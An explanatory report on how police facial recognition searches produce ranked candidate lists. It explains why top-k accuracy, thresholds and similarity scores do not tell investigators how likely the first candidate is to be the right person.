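# Top-k accuracy in facial recognition and the error of treating the first candidate as a match

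## How a police face search produces a list of candidates

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces and measures how alike they are. Police use it mostly to identify unknown people. They take a photograph of an unknown person (the probe), often a frame from a security camera, and search it against a database of photographs of people whose names they already have (the gallery). The search produces a candidate list of the gallery faces most similar to the probe, in order, with the closest at rank one.

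A system set to return fifty faces does so whether or not the person in the probe image is in the gallery. If that person is absent, the face at rank one is only the closest of fifty wrong people, and the list looks the same on the screen. Published tests usually report top-k accuracy, the share of searches that put the right person among the first k candidates, but they count only searches in which that person was in the gallery. A detective looking at a list does not know whether that is true of the search that produced it. Police have arrested innocent people after mistaking a candidate from such a list for the culprit.

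### Verification, search and live scanning

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs verification, or one-to-one comparison. It checks a claimed identity by comparing the person's face with one stored face, and stays locked if the two are not similar enough. A police search is one-to-many. Nobody has claimed an identity, so the software compares the face with many stored faces to look for who it might be. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* makes the same distinction, describing the police version as a check against a list of known faces that suggests possible matches.

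A search often cannot end in "no" as easily as verification can. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, current algorithms cannot indicate that a person is missing from the gallery without becoming worse at finding people who are in it.

The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* lists three ways British police use the technology. In retrospective facial recognition, officers search after the event using a still image from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and alert officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches almost at once. That search also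 returns a candidate list, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute. Police rely on ranked lists mostly in retrospective searches, so the rest of this report mainly covers those.

### From photograph to ranked list

A face search begins when someone chooses the picture to search with, called the probe. Under the New York City Police Department's *Facial Recognition* policy (2026), an investigator who has an image of an unidentified suspect, victim or witness sends it with a case number to a specially trained colleague. The colleague checks that the purpose is authorized, selects the probe from the images submitted, and asks for others if the quality is too poor. Many agencies have looser rules. Clare Garvie, in a 2023 article for the NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, writes that there is no national minimum standard for image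 quality and that some jurisdictions let officers search with a forensic sketch.

Many systems also let the user edit the probe before searching. The NYPD permits users to adjust its brightness, crop it and rotate it. Garvie lists investigations in which police went further and pasted another person's eyes over closed ones, replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet, or combined poor images of two different people. The algorithm cannot separate the original face from the additions, so the candidate list may partly reflect the editing. A New York City watchdog found that the NYPD's software still included a paintbrush and a way to export photographs for editing elsewhere, despite the department's written limits, according to *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* in the trade publication Biometric Update.

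A search can only list people whose photographs are in the gallery. The NYPD normally searches arrest and parole photographs. British forces can search about 19 million images of people in police custody, held in the Police National Database, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of that system. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that staff at London's Metropolitan Police told the data protection regulator they use the national database only when a search of their own system finds no match. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a study of American police practice, reported that an FBI unit could search the licence photographs of almost one in three US drivers. If the police have never arrested the culprit, a search of arrest photographs can only return other people. Adding millions of drivers makes the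 culprit more likely to be in the gallery, but it also adds more people who look like the culprit.

The software then finds the face in the image, crops it and shrinks it, typically to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide. A neural network converts this small picture into a template, a long row of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs so that pictures of the same person give similar templates, even when lighting, pose or age differ, and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Skin pores and single hairs vanish when the picture is shrunk, and the algorithm typically makes no use of the small scars and moles that a human examiner might use to tell two people apart.

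A piece of code called the comparator takes the probe's template and a gallery template and produces one number, the similarity score. Developers generally keep the formula secret, but the National Academies describe the usual idea. Each template marks a point in a space of many dimensions, and the code measures the distance between two points, or the angle between the lines that lead to them. A smaller distance gives a higher score. Most systems repeat this for every template in the gallery, so a gallery of N templates yields N scores, and then sort the scores from highest to lowest. (A sizable minority of search algorithms use an index or some other shortcut instead.)

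The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two settings that limit how much of the sorted list a person sees. One is the maximum number of candidates, K, and the other is the threshold, T, the score below which the system does not return a face. The candidate list is the K highest-scoring faces, minus any that score below T. With no threshold, the list has K faces, provided the gallery holds that many.

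In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 1, K is three, and the four most similar faces in the gallery score 0.91, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.69. The face at 0.91 belongs to the person in the probe. Without a threshold, the search returns the first three faces. If that person's photograph is removed from the gallery, the search still returns three faces, and the stranger who scored 0.74 moves up to rank one. A threshold of 0.8 would return one face in the first search and none in the second, which is correct both times. But if the probe is blurred and the right person scores only 0.72 while the other scores stay the same, that person falls to rank two, behind a stranger, and the threshold of 0.8 produces an empty list even though the right face is in the gallery.

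A low similarity score proves little, mainly because crime-scene pictures are often blurred. The photographs may show different people, or one of them may just be bad. It is also easy to read too much into a high score, because the score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Each developer uses its own scale, and the National Academies give examples that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. No standard defines what any value on those scales means. Some agencies hide the score from the user. Others display it as a percentage, a bare number or a row of stars, according to an affidavit by Garvie that the NACDL has published. The percentage is probably the most misleading, because "99%" beside a face looks like a 99 percent chance that it is the right person.

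### How long the list is, and who decides

A search can return anywhere from no candidates to several hundred. The federal audit *Face Recognition Technology* (GAO, 2016) reported that the FBI's national system returned between 2 and 50, depending on what the user asked for. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 in its test of the British system and added that lists in real use may be somewhat shorter. In her affidavit (source: NACDL), Garvie put the NYPD's lists at 200 or more and cited another department's documents in which one candidate ranked 319th.

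According to the National Academies, the system's owner usually sets K, the length of the candidate list, as a matter of policy. More rarely, the investigator running the search chooses it, for instance to look further down the ranking in a serious case. The National Academies also describe a threshold as unusual in criminal investigations. This makes sense because police who have only a poor image would rather look through many wrong faces than miss the right one, and they count on a human reviewer to reject the rest.

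The British national database, however, does apply a threshold. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the police raised it after the National Physical Laboratory found that the system returned more false matches for some demographic groups. The number of successful matches then fell along with the number of false ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the setting again later that month, after officers had reported on how the change worked in practice. So whether a search for someone who is not in the database returns an empty list or a full one can depend on an administrative decision that the detective in the case had no part in.

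### Who sees the list

A reviewer compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether any of them matches. At the NYPD, the reviewer compares eyes, ears, nose, mouth, hairline, scars and tattoos. The investigator who asked for the search runs a background check, other reviewers look at the proposed match, and a supervisor gives final approval. British police forces use trained operators, and an investigating officer then checks the result again. In most American jurisdictions, according to Garvie's NACDL article, the officer or analyst who does this work needs no training or certification. Some systems also show arrest records beside the faces, which may sway a reviewer toward a candidate whose past fits the crime.

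Police do not always work as written procedures describe. Biometric Update reports that the New York watchdog found that about a third of the searches recorded by the NYPD's Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor, though the watchdog also thought the written rule was ambiguous. Some units kept no record of peer review, so it is hard to know whether anyone did it.

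If the reviewer finds no likely match, the NYPD sends the investigator a report of negative results. This need not be rare, since only one of Detroit's nine searches in one year produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. When the reviewer does choose someone, the investigator sees only a small part of the list. The Perpetual Line-Up describes FBI specialists who narrowed the results to the top one or two photographs. The NYPD attaches a "possible match report" to the case file. Its policy lists the probe and a legal warning among the report's contents, but not the candidates the reviewer rejected. An investigator who receives such a report has a face and a name, but little sense of how many similar faces the search returned.

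Police call the result of a face search an investigative lead, meaning that it suggests whom to investigate but does not itself establish identity. Michigan's state police print on their reports that the result "is not probable cause to arrest", probable cause being the grounds American law requires for an arrest. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires a similar statement with every result the center sends out, and the US Department of Justice recommends that officers look through the top candidates before concentrating on one. In Britain, the equivalent phrase is that results are intelligence and not evidence.

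A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of British officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match. Training might correct such ignorance. Automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves or neglecting evidence against it, is harder to deal with because it can also affect people who know the rules. The inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, but that finding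 alone does not show whether bias or ignorance was the cause.

Witnesses normally don't see the candidate list. Investigators may put the chosen candidate's photograph in a photo lineup, where the other pictures show people known to be innocent, and ask the witness to pick someone. Some jurisdictions let investigators show a single photograph to a witness who already knows the suspect. In both cases, software selected the face because it resembles the one in the probe image, and the witness may not know that.

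The judge who decides on an arrest warrant often learns the least about the search. Warrant applications frequently fail to mention facial recognition, Garvie writes for the NACDL. Some name only the company or the database, and others leave out the search altogether, without explaining how the police got from a picture of a stranger to the person they want to arrest. Few agencies have rules for keeping the search results or the reviewer's notes, so the candidate list may no longer exist by the time a defense lawyer asks for it.

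## What rank-one and top-ten accuracy measure

Testers measure how well a face search works by running searches whose answers they already know. In a mated search, the gallery contains another photograph of the person in the probe, called the mate. In a non-mated search, the gallery has no photograph of that person. Top-k accuracy is the share of mated searches in which the right person is among the first k candidates. It is called rank-one accuracy when k is one and top-ten accuracy when k is ten.

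Suppose a tester runs ten mated searches, and the right person appears at ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30. The right person is first in six of the ten searches, so rank-one accuracy is 60%. They are in the first ten in nine searches, so top-ten accuracy is 90%. The last search fails on both measures, although a reviewer who looked at all of the first thirty faces would have seen the right one.

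The cumulative match curve (or cumulative match characteristic) plots top-k accuracy against k. In this example it starts at 60%, climbs to 70% at k = 2, 80% at k = 4 and 90% at k = 9, then stays flat until k = 30, where it reaches 100%. The curve never falls, because anyone among the first ten candidates is also among the first twenty. A vendor can therefore report higher accuracy for the same algorithm by quoting a larger k.

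The extra accuracy has a cost that the curve leaves out. If each person has one photograph in the gallery, the ten searches show the reviewer the following numbers of faces:

| Candidates shown per search (k) | Searches that list the right person | Top-k accuracy | Faces of other people shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 13 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 91 |
| 30 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 290 |
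| 50 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 490 |

Extending the candidate list from one to ten includes the right person in three more searches, but the reviewer also sees 87 more innocent people. If the list is extended from thirty to fifty, the reviewer sees another 200 innocent people and the right person appears in no additional searches.

Now suppose the tester runs ten more searches with photographs of people who are not in the gallery. All ten lists begin with a stranger, so a stranger is now first on fourteen of the twenty lists. Rank-one accuracy is still 60%, because it counts only the mated searches, and adding a thousand more non-mated searches would not change it. To work out how likely a first candidate is to be the right person, one also needs to know how often the person searched for is in the gallery.

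A "closed-set" test contains only mated searches. Such searches are rare in practice, but examples include identifying passengers on a cruise ship that has enrolled them all and identifying air crash victims from dental records. Police searches are open-set, meaning that some of the people police look for are in the gallery and some are not. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that too many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches and report the rank-one score by default. The three work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which tests face recognition algorithms from developers worldwide.

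### The two error rates

NIST describes a search with three quantities. N is the number of people enrolled in the gallery, R is the number of candidates someone examines, and T is the threshold. Two error rates follow from them. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, covers the mated searches:

FNIR(N, R, T) = mated searches in which the right person is outside the top R or scores below T ÷ all mated searches

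The false positive identification rate covers the non-mated searches:

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return at least one candidate scoring T or higher ÷ all non-mated searches

Top-k accuracy is a special case of the first formula. NIST requires every similarity score to be zero or more, so with T = 0 nobody can fall below the threshold, and the only way to miss is to rank too low. FNIR(N, k, 0) is then the share of mated searches in which the right person is outside the first k. The remaining searches are the successes, which gives

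top-k accuracy = 1 − FNIR(N, k, 0).

In the example above, the right person was outside the first ten candidates in one search in ten, so FNIR(N, 10, 0) is 10% and top-ten accuracy is 90%. FPIR is not in this equation, and a developer could improve top-k accuracy without changing FPIR.

R is missing from the second formula because FPIR depends only on the highest-scoring stranger. If that face is below the threshold, so are all the others. A search that returns one stranger therefore counts the same as a search that returns fifty. NIST separately measures selectivity, the average number of wrong candidates that a non-mated search returns at or above the threshold. For a fixed list of fifty with no threshold, selectivity is fifty.

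Most advertisements quote hit rates, but NIST prefers to publish miss rates because, as Grother and colleagues explain, people stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100. A drop in hit rate from 98.5% to 97%, for example, doubles the number of misses but looks small. NIST's miss rate also includes searches in which the software crashed or found no face in the probe, which a developer might be tempted to leave out.

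### Reviewing a list or setting a threshold

NIST distinguishes two ways of using a search. In investigation mode, the score threshold T is zero, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, and a person always reviews them. In identification mode, T is above zero, and people review the results less often, for instance to check an alarm.

The false positive identification rate in investigation mode is 100%, since a search for someone who isn't enrolled still returns a full list. The software leaves the reviewer to reject all the wrong candidates, so a false positive doesn't necessarily lead the police to accuse someone. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of its own NIST results, describes investigation mode as the one intended to test law enforcement uses. In the identification experiment from the same round of tests, the threshold was set so that no more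 than 0.3% of searches for people who weren't enrolled would return any candidates.

The choice of threshold depends largely on how much work the reviewers can do. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that searches for fraud among 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review ten cases an hour. The office can review 240 cases in 24 hours, so it might set its threshold to produce false positives in 2.4% of searches. A detective with one picture from a bank robbery may have only one search to run, and in a high-profile case the police might ask for a thousand candidates and look at all of them.

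Searches of the British national database fall between these modes, since operators review only candidates whose scores reach a threshold. Top-k accuracy measured without a threshold would overstate how often operators see the right person, because some correct faces would score too low to appear.

The size of the gallery affects the two kinds of error differently. Adding people lowers top-k accuracy only slightly. NEC-2, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of mated searches of a gallery of 640,000 people, and in 0.31% when the gallery held 12 million. Most of the added people score lower than the right person, so they rarely rank first.

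In a non-mated search there is no right person to outrank them. Each additional stranger is another chance for somebody to reach the threshold. If f is the chance that a single comparison between two different people does so, and f is the same for everyone, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when f is very small.

The largest gallery tested by Grother and colleagues held 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people. At a threshold that produced a false positive in one of every 400 non-mated searches, the system made about one false match per 10 billion comparisons. A system that is extremely rarely wrong when it compares two faces can therefore still be wrong fairly often when it searches millions.

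The assumption that f is the same for everyone is unrealistic. NIST (2022) uses a fuller version of the formula that gives each combination of age, sex and country of birth its own false match rate and multiplies that rate by the number of such people in the gallery. The false positive rate for a given probe thus depends on who is enrolled as well as how many. Multiplying by the number of people is also only a model, and NIST points to an algorithm whose false positives do not grow in proportion to gallery size.

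### NIST's results

The 2019 report covers 203 algorithms and measures both kinds of error. NIST has since updated it with results for newer algorithms. For the main test, NIST enrolled mugshots of up to 12 million people from routine American police work, then searched for 154,549 of them using a more recent photograph of each. It also ran 331,254 searches for people it had left out of the gallery. The algorithms' developers never had access to the photographs.

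With 12 million people enrolled, one earlier mugshot each and no threshold, the NEC-2 algorithm missed the right person at rank one in 0.31% of mated searches, a rank-one accuracy of 99.69%. Microsoft-5 missed 0.52%. When NIST counted the first fifty candidates instead, Microsoft-5 missed 0.21% and NEC-2 missed 0.25%. The choice of k can therefore determine which vendor's algorithm ranks as more accurate. Reading further down the list also adds little in absolute terms when the photographs are this good, because the best algorithms nearly always put the right person first or leave them off the list.

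Miss rates are much higher with a strict threshold. Yitu-5, from the Chinese company Yitu, missed only 0.55% of mated searches at rank one. When NIST set the threshold so that just one in a thousand non-mated searches would return anyone, the same algorithm missed 11.1% on the same gallery. Since somebody else ranked first in at most 0.55% of mated searches, Yitu-5 must have put the right person first with a score too low to pass in at least 10.5%, and all of these searches count as successes in rank-one accuracy.

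The threshold would have cut the number of non-mated searches (those for people not in the database) that returned any candidates from all 331,254 to about 331. With most of the 2018 algorithms, an agency could have very few misses or very few false positives, but not both.

Grother and colleagues warn that this overlap is common. For at least 5% of images, they write, the search often returns the right person at rank one, but with a score so low that "true and false matches become indistinguishable", and a person then has to decide. This matters for police because someone who sees only rank and score may be unable to tell a low-scoring correct match from a stranger, even when the system's rank-one accuracy is high.

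The scores of correct and wrong matches overlap because poor photographs, or photographs taken far apart in time, lower the scores of correct matches, while twins, siblings and look-alikes produce wrong matches with high scores. If an identical twin of the culprit is in the gallery and the culprit is not, the twin will typically come first, often with a score above even a strict threshold. Clerical errors add to the apparent false positives, since a correct match can be counted as false when the same person is enrolled under two names.

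Algorithms have improved since then. By early 2023 the French company Idemia had reached a rank-one accuracy of 99.88% on the gallery of 12 million. In July 2024 ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reported that an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of mated searches at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. (FRTE, for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, is the current name of NIST's test.) At the same false positive rate, the leading algorithm in the 2019 report missed 7.9% in searches of the 26.1 million photographs. But NIST uses several sets of photographs and several gallery sizes, so the two figures are comparable only if these were the same. If NEC's result holds for large mugshot galleries, weak scores should now affect well under 5% of searches with the best software and good pictures.

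All of these failures still occur with current software. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 presentation, NIST's Patrick Grother describes enrolling a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, even from a photograph taken in full profile. But one of the harder pictures produced only a weak match at rank one. For another, a single algorithm found him, at rank 15, and other attempts left him outside the first fifty. Pictures of one man can't establish how common such failures are. The presentation also reports that, in searches of 12 million mugshots, some strangers still score as high as some correct matches.

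Grother says that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the software is recent and among the best, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the image has not been manipulated and has only limited quality problems. The gallery must also contain a photograph of the person, a condition assumed in every top-k score.

### Questions to ask of an advertised accuracy figure

Rank-one accuracy is the percentage of mated searches that put the right person first. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* stated in 2023 that Idemia "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces", but 12 million was the size of the gallery, not the number of searches. The 2019 test, with a gallery of the same size, used 154,549 mated searches. A score of 99.88 percent means that about one mated search in 830 failed to put the right person first.

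A buyer should also ask what k and the threshold were, and how often searches for people not in the gallery (non-mated searches) returned a candidate at that threshold. ROC (2025), an American vendor, announced top marks in NIST's tests and advertised its rank-one miss rates on a gallery of 1.6 million. Those rates help a police force estimate how often the software would find an enrolled suspect, but not how often it would return a high-scoring stranger when the suspect isn't enrolled. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lists investigation and identification results separately, so a buyer can look up both for the same algorithm.

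Rankings and percentage improvements do not show the actual error rates. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in all of NIST's mugshot identification tests, including the one with 12 million people, and 40% fewer errors in searches of visa and border photographs. First place shows only that the other entrants did worse. A 40% reduction could take an error rate from 10% to 6% or from 0.10% to 0.06%, and the actual rates matter far more to a police force than the percentage reduction.

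Rank-one accuracy depends on how many people are in the gallery and how many photographs of each person it holds. When NIST tested the NEC-2 algorithm on a gallery of 12 million people, the rank-one miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.14% when all of a person's earlier mugshots were enrolled instead of one. A police force whose gallery holds a single old photograph of most people cannot assume it will get the lower rate.

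NIST published a second set of miss rates after removing profile views, pictures without a face and photographs filed under the wrong name. This lowered NEC-2's miss rate from 0.31% to 0.13%. The correction is fair for comparing algorithms on frontal portraits, but real galleries contain such pictures, and Grother and colleagues say that users should add an allowance for them to every miss rate in the report.

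A police force may not be running the version of an algorithm that NIST tested. The algorithm NEC submitted in June 2018 missed 3.20% of mated searches at rank one, while the one it submitted that October missed 0.31%. A force that bought the software before an upgrade may still be using the weaker version under the same company's name, and Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a risk in 2026.

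The buyer should then ask what kind of photographs the tester searched with and whether the test included the people who review the list. A result from posed mugshots may not hold for a blurred frame from a shop camera. NIST's test ended when the software returned its candidates, so even a perfect top-ten score doesn't show how often a reviewer would pick the right face out of the ten, or reject all ten when the right face isn't there.

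## How likely the first candidate is to be the right person

To find out how often the first candidate on a real list is the right person, a police force needs both the rank-one accuracy and the enrolled share, which is the share of its searches where the person in the probe is in the gallery. The calculation is one multiplication or division, but police seldom know the enrolled share.

### Without a threshold

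For the first candidate to be right, the person in the probe must be in the gallery and the software must rank them above everyone else. Rank-one accuracy is the chance of the second, given the first, so

chance that the first candidate is right = enrolled share × rank-one accuracy.

Searches for people who aren't in the gallery contribute nothing, because all of them put a stranger first.

In an invented example, a police force runs 1,000 searches with software that has a rank-one accuracy of 80% and a top-ten accuracy of 95%. The table shows the results if half of the people searched for are in the gallery, and if only a fifth are.

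| Result of 1,000 searches (invented) | 50% enrolled | 20% enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| The right person is first | 400 | 160 |
| The right person is second to tenth | 75 | 30 |
| All ten candidates are wrong | 525 | 810 |

When half of the people searched for are in the gallery, the first candidate is right 40% of the time, although the vendor could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy. When a fifth are in the gallery, the first candidate is right 16% of the time. Of the 525 lists in the first column that don't include the right person, 500 come from searches that couldn't have succeeded because the person wasn't in the gallery, and the other 25 are failures of the software.

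When half the people searched for are enrolled, the first candidate is wrong in 600 searches, and the right person is among the other nine candidates in 75 of those. So when a reviewer correctly rejects the first candidate, there is a one in eight chance that the right person is among the other nine. With a fifth enrolled, the chance is 30 in 840, or less than 4%.

Better software can't make the first candidate right more often than the person searched for is enrolled. If a fifth of the people searched for are enrolled, a perfect algorithm would put the right person first in 20% of searches. NEC-2 had a rank-one accuracy of 99.69% in NIST's test with 12 million mugshots. If the force bought it and got the same accuracy on its own pictures, the first candidate would be right in 19.9% of searches, instead of 16%.

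### With a threshold

When a search can return nobody, it makes more sense to ask how often the first candidate is right in the searches that return someone. That means dividing the correct first candidates by all the first candidates returned. The wrong ones come from two places: mated searches in which a stranger ranks first, and non-mated searches in which a stranger reaches the threshold. If E is the enrolled share, c is the share of mated searches that return the right person first, w is the share of mated searches that return a stranger first, and FPIR is the false positive identification rate, then

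share of returned first candidates that are right = (E × c) ÷ (E × c + E × w + (1 − E) × FPIR).

Suppose the force in the example adds a threshold, and half the people are enrolled. The threshold keeps 300 of the 400 correct first candidates. It also lets through 10 strangers from mated searches and 25 from non-mated ones. The searches therefore return 335 first candidates, of whom 300, or about 90%, are right. The other 665 searches return no candidate.

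The threshold has removed most of the wrong first candidates and a quarter of the right ones. An empty list also doesn't prove that the person is missing from the gallery. Only 310 of the 500 mated searches returned any candidates, so 190 of the 665 empty lists came from searches for people who were enrolled.

The results below use this example's rates, where c is 60%, w is 2% and FPIR is 5%, and only the enrolled share changes.

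| Enrolled share | First candidate right, no threshold | First candidates returned with the threshold | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 506 | 480 (95%) |
| 50% | 40% | 335 | 300 (90%) |
| 20% | 16% | 164 | 120 (73%) |
| 10% | 8% | 107 | 60 (56%) |

The software, the threshold and both published error rates are the same in all four rows. A police force that searches mostly for people with arrest records could reasonably take a returned candidate seriously, but for a force in the last row, almost half of the returned candidates would be the wrong person.

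Published false positive rates usually leave out the strangers returned in mated searches (the 10 in the example), because NIST's definition covers only non-mated searches. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* describes an experiment in which a wrong match counts as a false positive even when the right person is in the gallery. A police force should count wrong matches this way if it wants to know how often a search will point it to the wrong person.

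With good photographs and a strict threshold, the results can be excellent. In 2021, Grother and colleagues reported on searches of 12 million mugshots in which only one in a thousand searches for people not in the database returned anyone. The two best algorithms failed to return the right person in 3% to 5% of searches for people who were in it. If a fifth of the people searched for were in the database, 1,000 such searches would return about 190 correct first candidates and one or two wrong ones. So a first candidate is not always weak evidence. But most American police searches have no threshold, and crime-scene pictures are usually much worse than mugshots.

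In live scanning, the enrolled share is very low because almost no one who walks past a camera is on the watchlist. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) cites an independent review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police. The review could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. Some of the other 34 were not proven wrong, so the share of correct matches was at least 19%. Image quality probably also contributed to the low figure, but a system that scans thousands of strangers needs an extremely low false positive rate for most of its alerts to be right.

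### Why police seldom know the enrolled share

The main obstacle is that a failed search doesn't show why it failed. If no candidate looks right, the culprit may be missing from the gallery, or the picture may be too poor for the software to find them. Police won't learn which unless they solve the case.

Grother and colleagues write the enrolled share as β, and in law enforcement they equate it with the recidivism rate (the rate at which people offend again). This makes sense for arrest photographs, since someone arrested for the first time has no earlier mugshot to find. But for a crime-scene picture, the relevant figure is the share of culprits whom police have already photographed in the places that contribute to the gallery. A national reoffending statistic may be a poor substitute, because it covers people who have been caught before and is little help in estimating how many crimes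 are committed by people who haven't.

The enrolled share also varies with the kind of case. Grother and colleagues suggest that it may be high for a hotel-room theft that looks like an "insider job", presumably because the gallery would contain the hotel's staff. It can also differ between two searches with the same picture. When London's Metropolitan Police search the national database after finding no match in their own system, the first search has already filtered out many cases involving people whom London police have photographed, so the enrolled share in the second search could be quite different from that for all London cases.

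The enrolled share also determines how much work the reviewer has, which is why Grother and colleagues introduce β. Their formula assumes that a reviewer stops on reaching the right person and otherwise looks at the whole list. If the list has fifty faces and the software always ranks the right person first when they are enrolled, a search for an enrolled person takes one comparison and any other search takes fifty. The average is 25.5 faces per search if half of the people are enrolled and 40.2 if a fifth are, so even with perfect software, reviewers would spend most of their time looking at the wrong people.

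### How a force could estimate it

One approach is to take a sample of solved cases and check whether the culprit's photograph was in the gallery on the day of the search. The sample should leave out cases that police solved through the face search, because the culprit in those had to be in the gallery. Ideally, it would also leave out cases solved through fingerprint or DNA databases, because people in those databases are more likely to have a mugshot. Cases in which someone caught the culprit at the scene would be better, though they may differ from those in which police need a face search.

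A force that uses a threshold can also work backwards from how often its searches return anyone. If r is that share, and m is the share of mated searches that return anyone, then r = E × m + (1 − E) × FPIR, which rearranges to

E = (r − FPIR) ÷ (m − FPIR).

In the invented example, 33.5% of all searches and 62% of mated searches returned someone, and FPIR was 5%. The formula gives an enrolled share of (33.5 − 5) ÷ (62 − 5), or 50%, which matches the share in the example. The method needs error rates measured on pictures like the force's own, and errors in those rates matter more when few of the people searched for are enrolled. If 16.4% of searches return someone, the formula gives an enrolled share of 20%. But if blurred pictures had raised the real FPIR to 10%, and 62% of mated searches still returned someone, the correct share would be 12%.

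The number of leads is a poor guide to the share of searched people who are in the gallery. Detroit's nine searches in one year produced one lead, but that lead may have been wrong, and some of the other eight people may have been in the gallery. NIST's main mugshot test is no guide either, because NIST chose the share of searches, about 32%, in which the person was in the gallery. Until a force has better evidence, it could calculate the result for several plausible shares, as in the table above, and treat the range as its answer.

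### Why a score of "85%" is not a probability

A NIST presentation shows how much developers' scoring scales differ by comparing two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave the pair a score of 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both scores were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair 0.562, which was a failed match. Someone who read these scores as percentages would think NEC's failed match (56%) was better than Paravision's strong one (41%).

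The presentation makes the scores comparable by adding the false match rate, which is how often photographs of two different people would score at least as high. This rate was below one in two million for the two recent algorithms, one in 500 for NEC's old one, and 48% for a 2014 algorithm from Cogent.

The false match rate is more informative than the raw score, but it isn't the probability that the match is wrong. It measures how often two different people look this alike, while a detective needs to know how often two faces that look this alike belong to different people. If one stranger in two million reaches a given score, a search of a gallery of 12 million will find about six strangers who reach it, on average, and if the culprit is not enrolled, all of them are innocent.

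The chance that a first candidate with a given score is right also depends on the share of searched people who are enrolled. Suppose, in another invented example, that the software displays "85%" beside a correct first candidate in 4% of mated searches, beside a stranger who ranks first in 1% of non-mated searches, and never beside a stranger in a mated search. In 1,000 searches with half of the people enrolled, 20 first candidates with that score are right and 5 are wrong, so a first candidate marked "85%" has an 80% chance of being right. With a fifth enrolled, 8 are right and 8 are wrong, so the chance is 50%.

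A developer could turn scores into probabilities by running many searches with known answers and recording how often first candidates with each score were right. But those probabilities would hold only for similar pictures, a similar gallery and a similar share of searches for people who are in the gallery. A percentage built into the software before it is shipped can't account for all of these, and users can't tell from the screen whether anyone tested the scores this way.

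### What a larger gallery does

Suppose the false match rate at a certain threshold is one in a million, the gallery contains a million people, and the person in the probe isn't one of them. Each comparison has a 99.9999% chance of correctly staying below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%, so about 63% of such searches would return at least one innocent person. That share would be about 10% with 100,000 people in the gallery and nearly 100% with ten million.

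A false match rate of one in a million is therefore a weak standard for a large gallery. In its slides, the vendor ROC suggests that benchmarks comparing one face with another should start using rates of one in ten million or one in a hundred million. In the example, these would lower the 63% to about 10% and 1%, respectively. The best algorithms can be set even more strictly, as shown by NIST's figure of one false match per 10 billion comparisons.

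The formula can be wrong in either direction. It assumes that comparisons are independent, but a blurred face, or one behind thick-framed glasses, may resemble many people in the gallery at once. If a tenth of searches return ten false candidates each and the rest return none, the average is one per search, but only 10% of searches return an innocent person, not the 63% the formula predicts. Grother and colleagues describe the relationship between the two measures as complicated for this reason. The formula could also predict too few false candidates if the developer measured the false match rate on clear photographs of unrelated people, and the actual searches use worse pictures or the gallery includes relatives.

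Relatives are common in large galleries. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.3% of recent births in the United States. NIST's mugshot collection covers about 12.3 million people, and Grother and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of them are twins, if twins are arrested as often as anyone else. They also checked 1,839 of the highest-scoring pairs of supposedly different people for duplicate records of the same person, but found these very difficult to tell from twins and look-alikes. They removed only 57 clear mistakes, including six in which the software had matched faces printed on T-shirts.

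Some algorithms also depart from the formula by design, because they search an index or adjust scores for gallery size. The score for two photographs of the same person can then depend on who else is enrolled, which is another reason not to compare scores from different systems.

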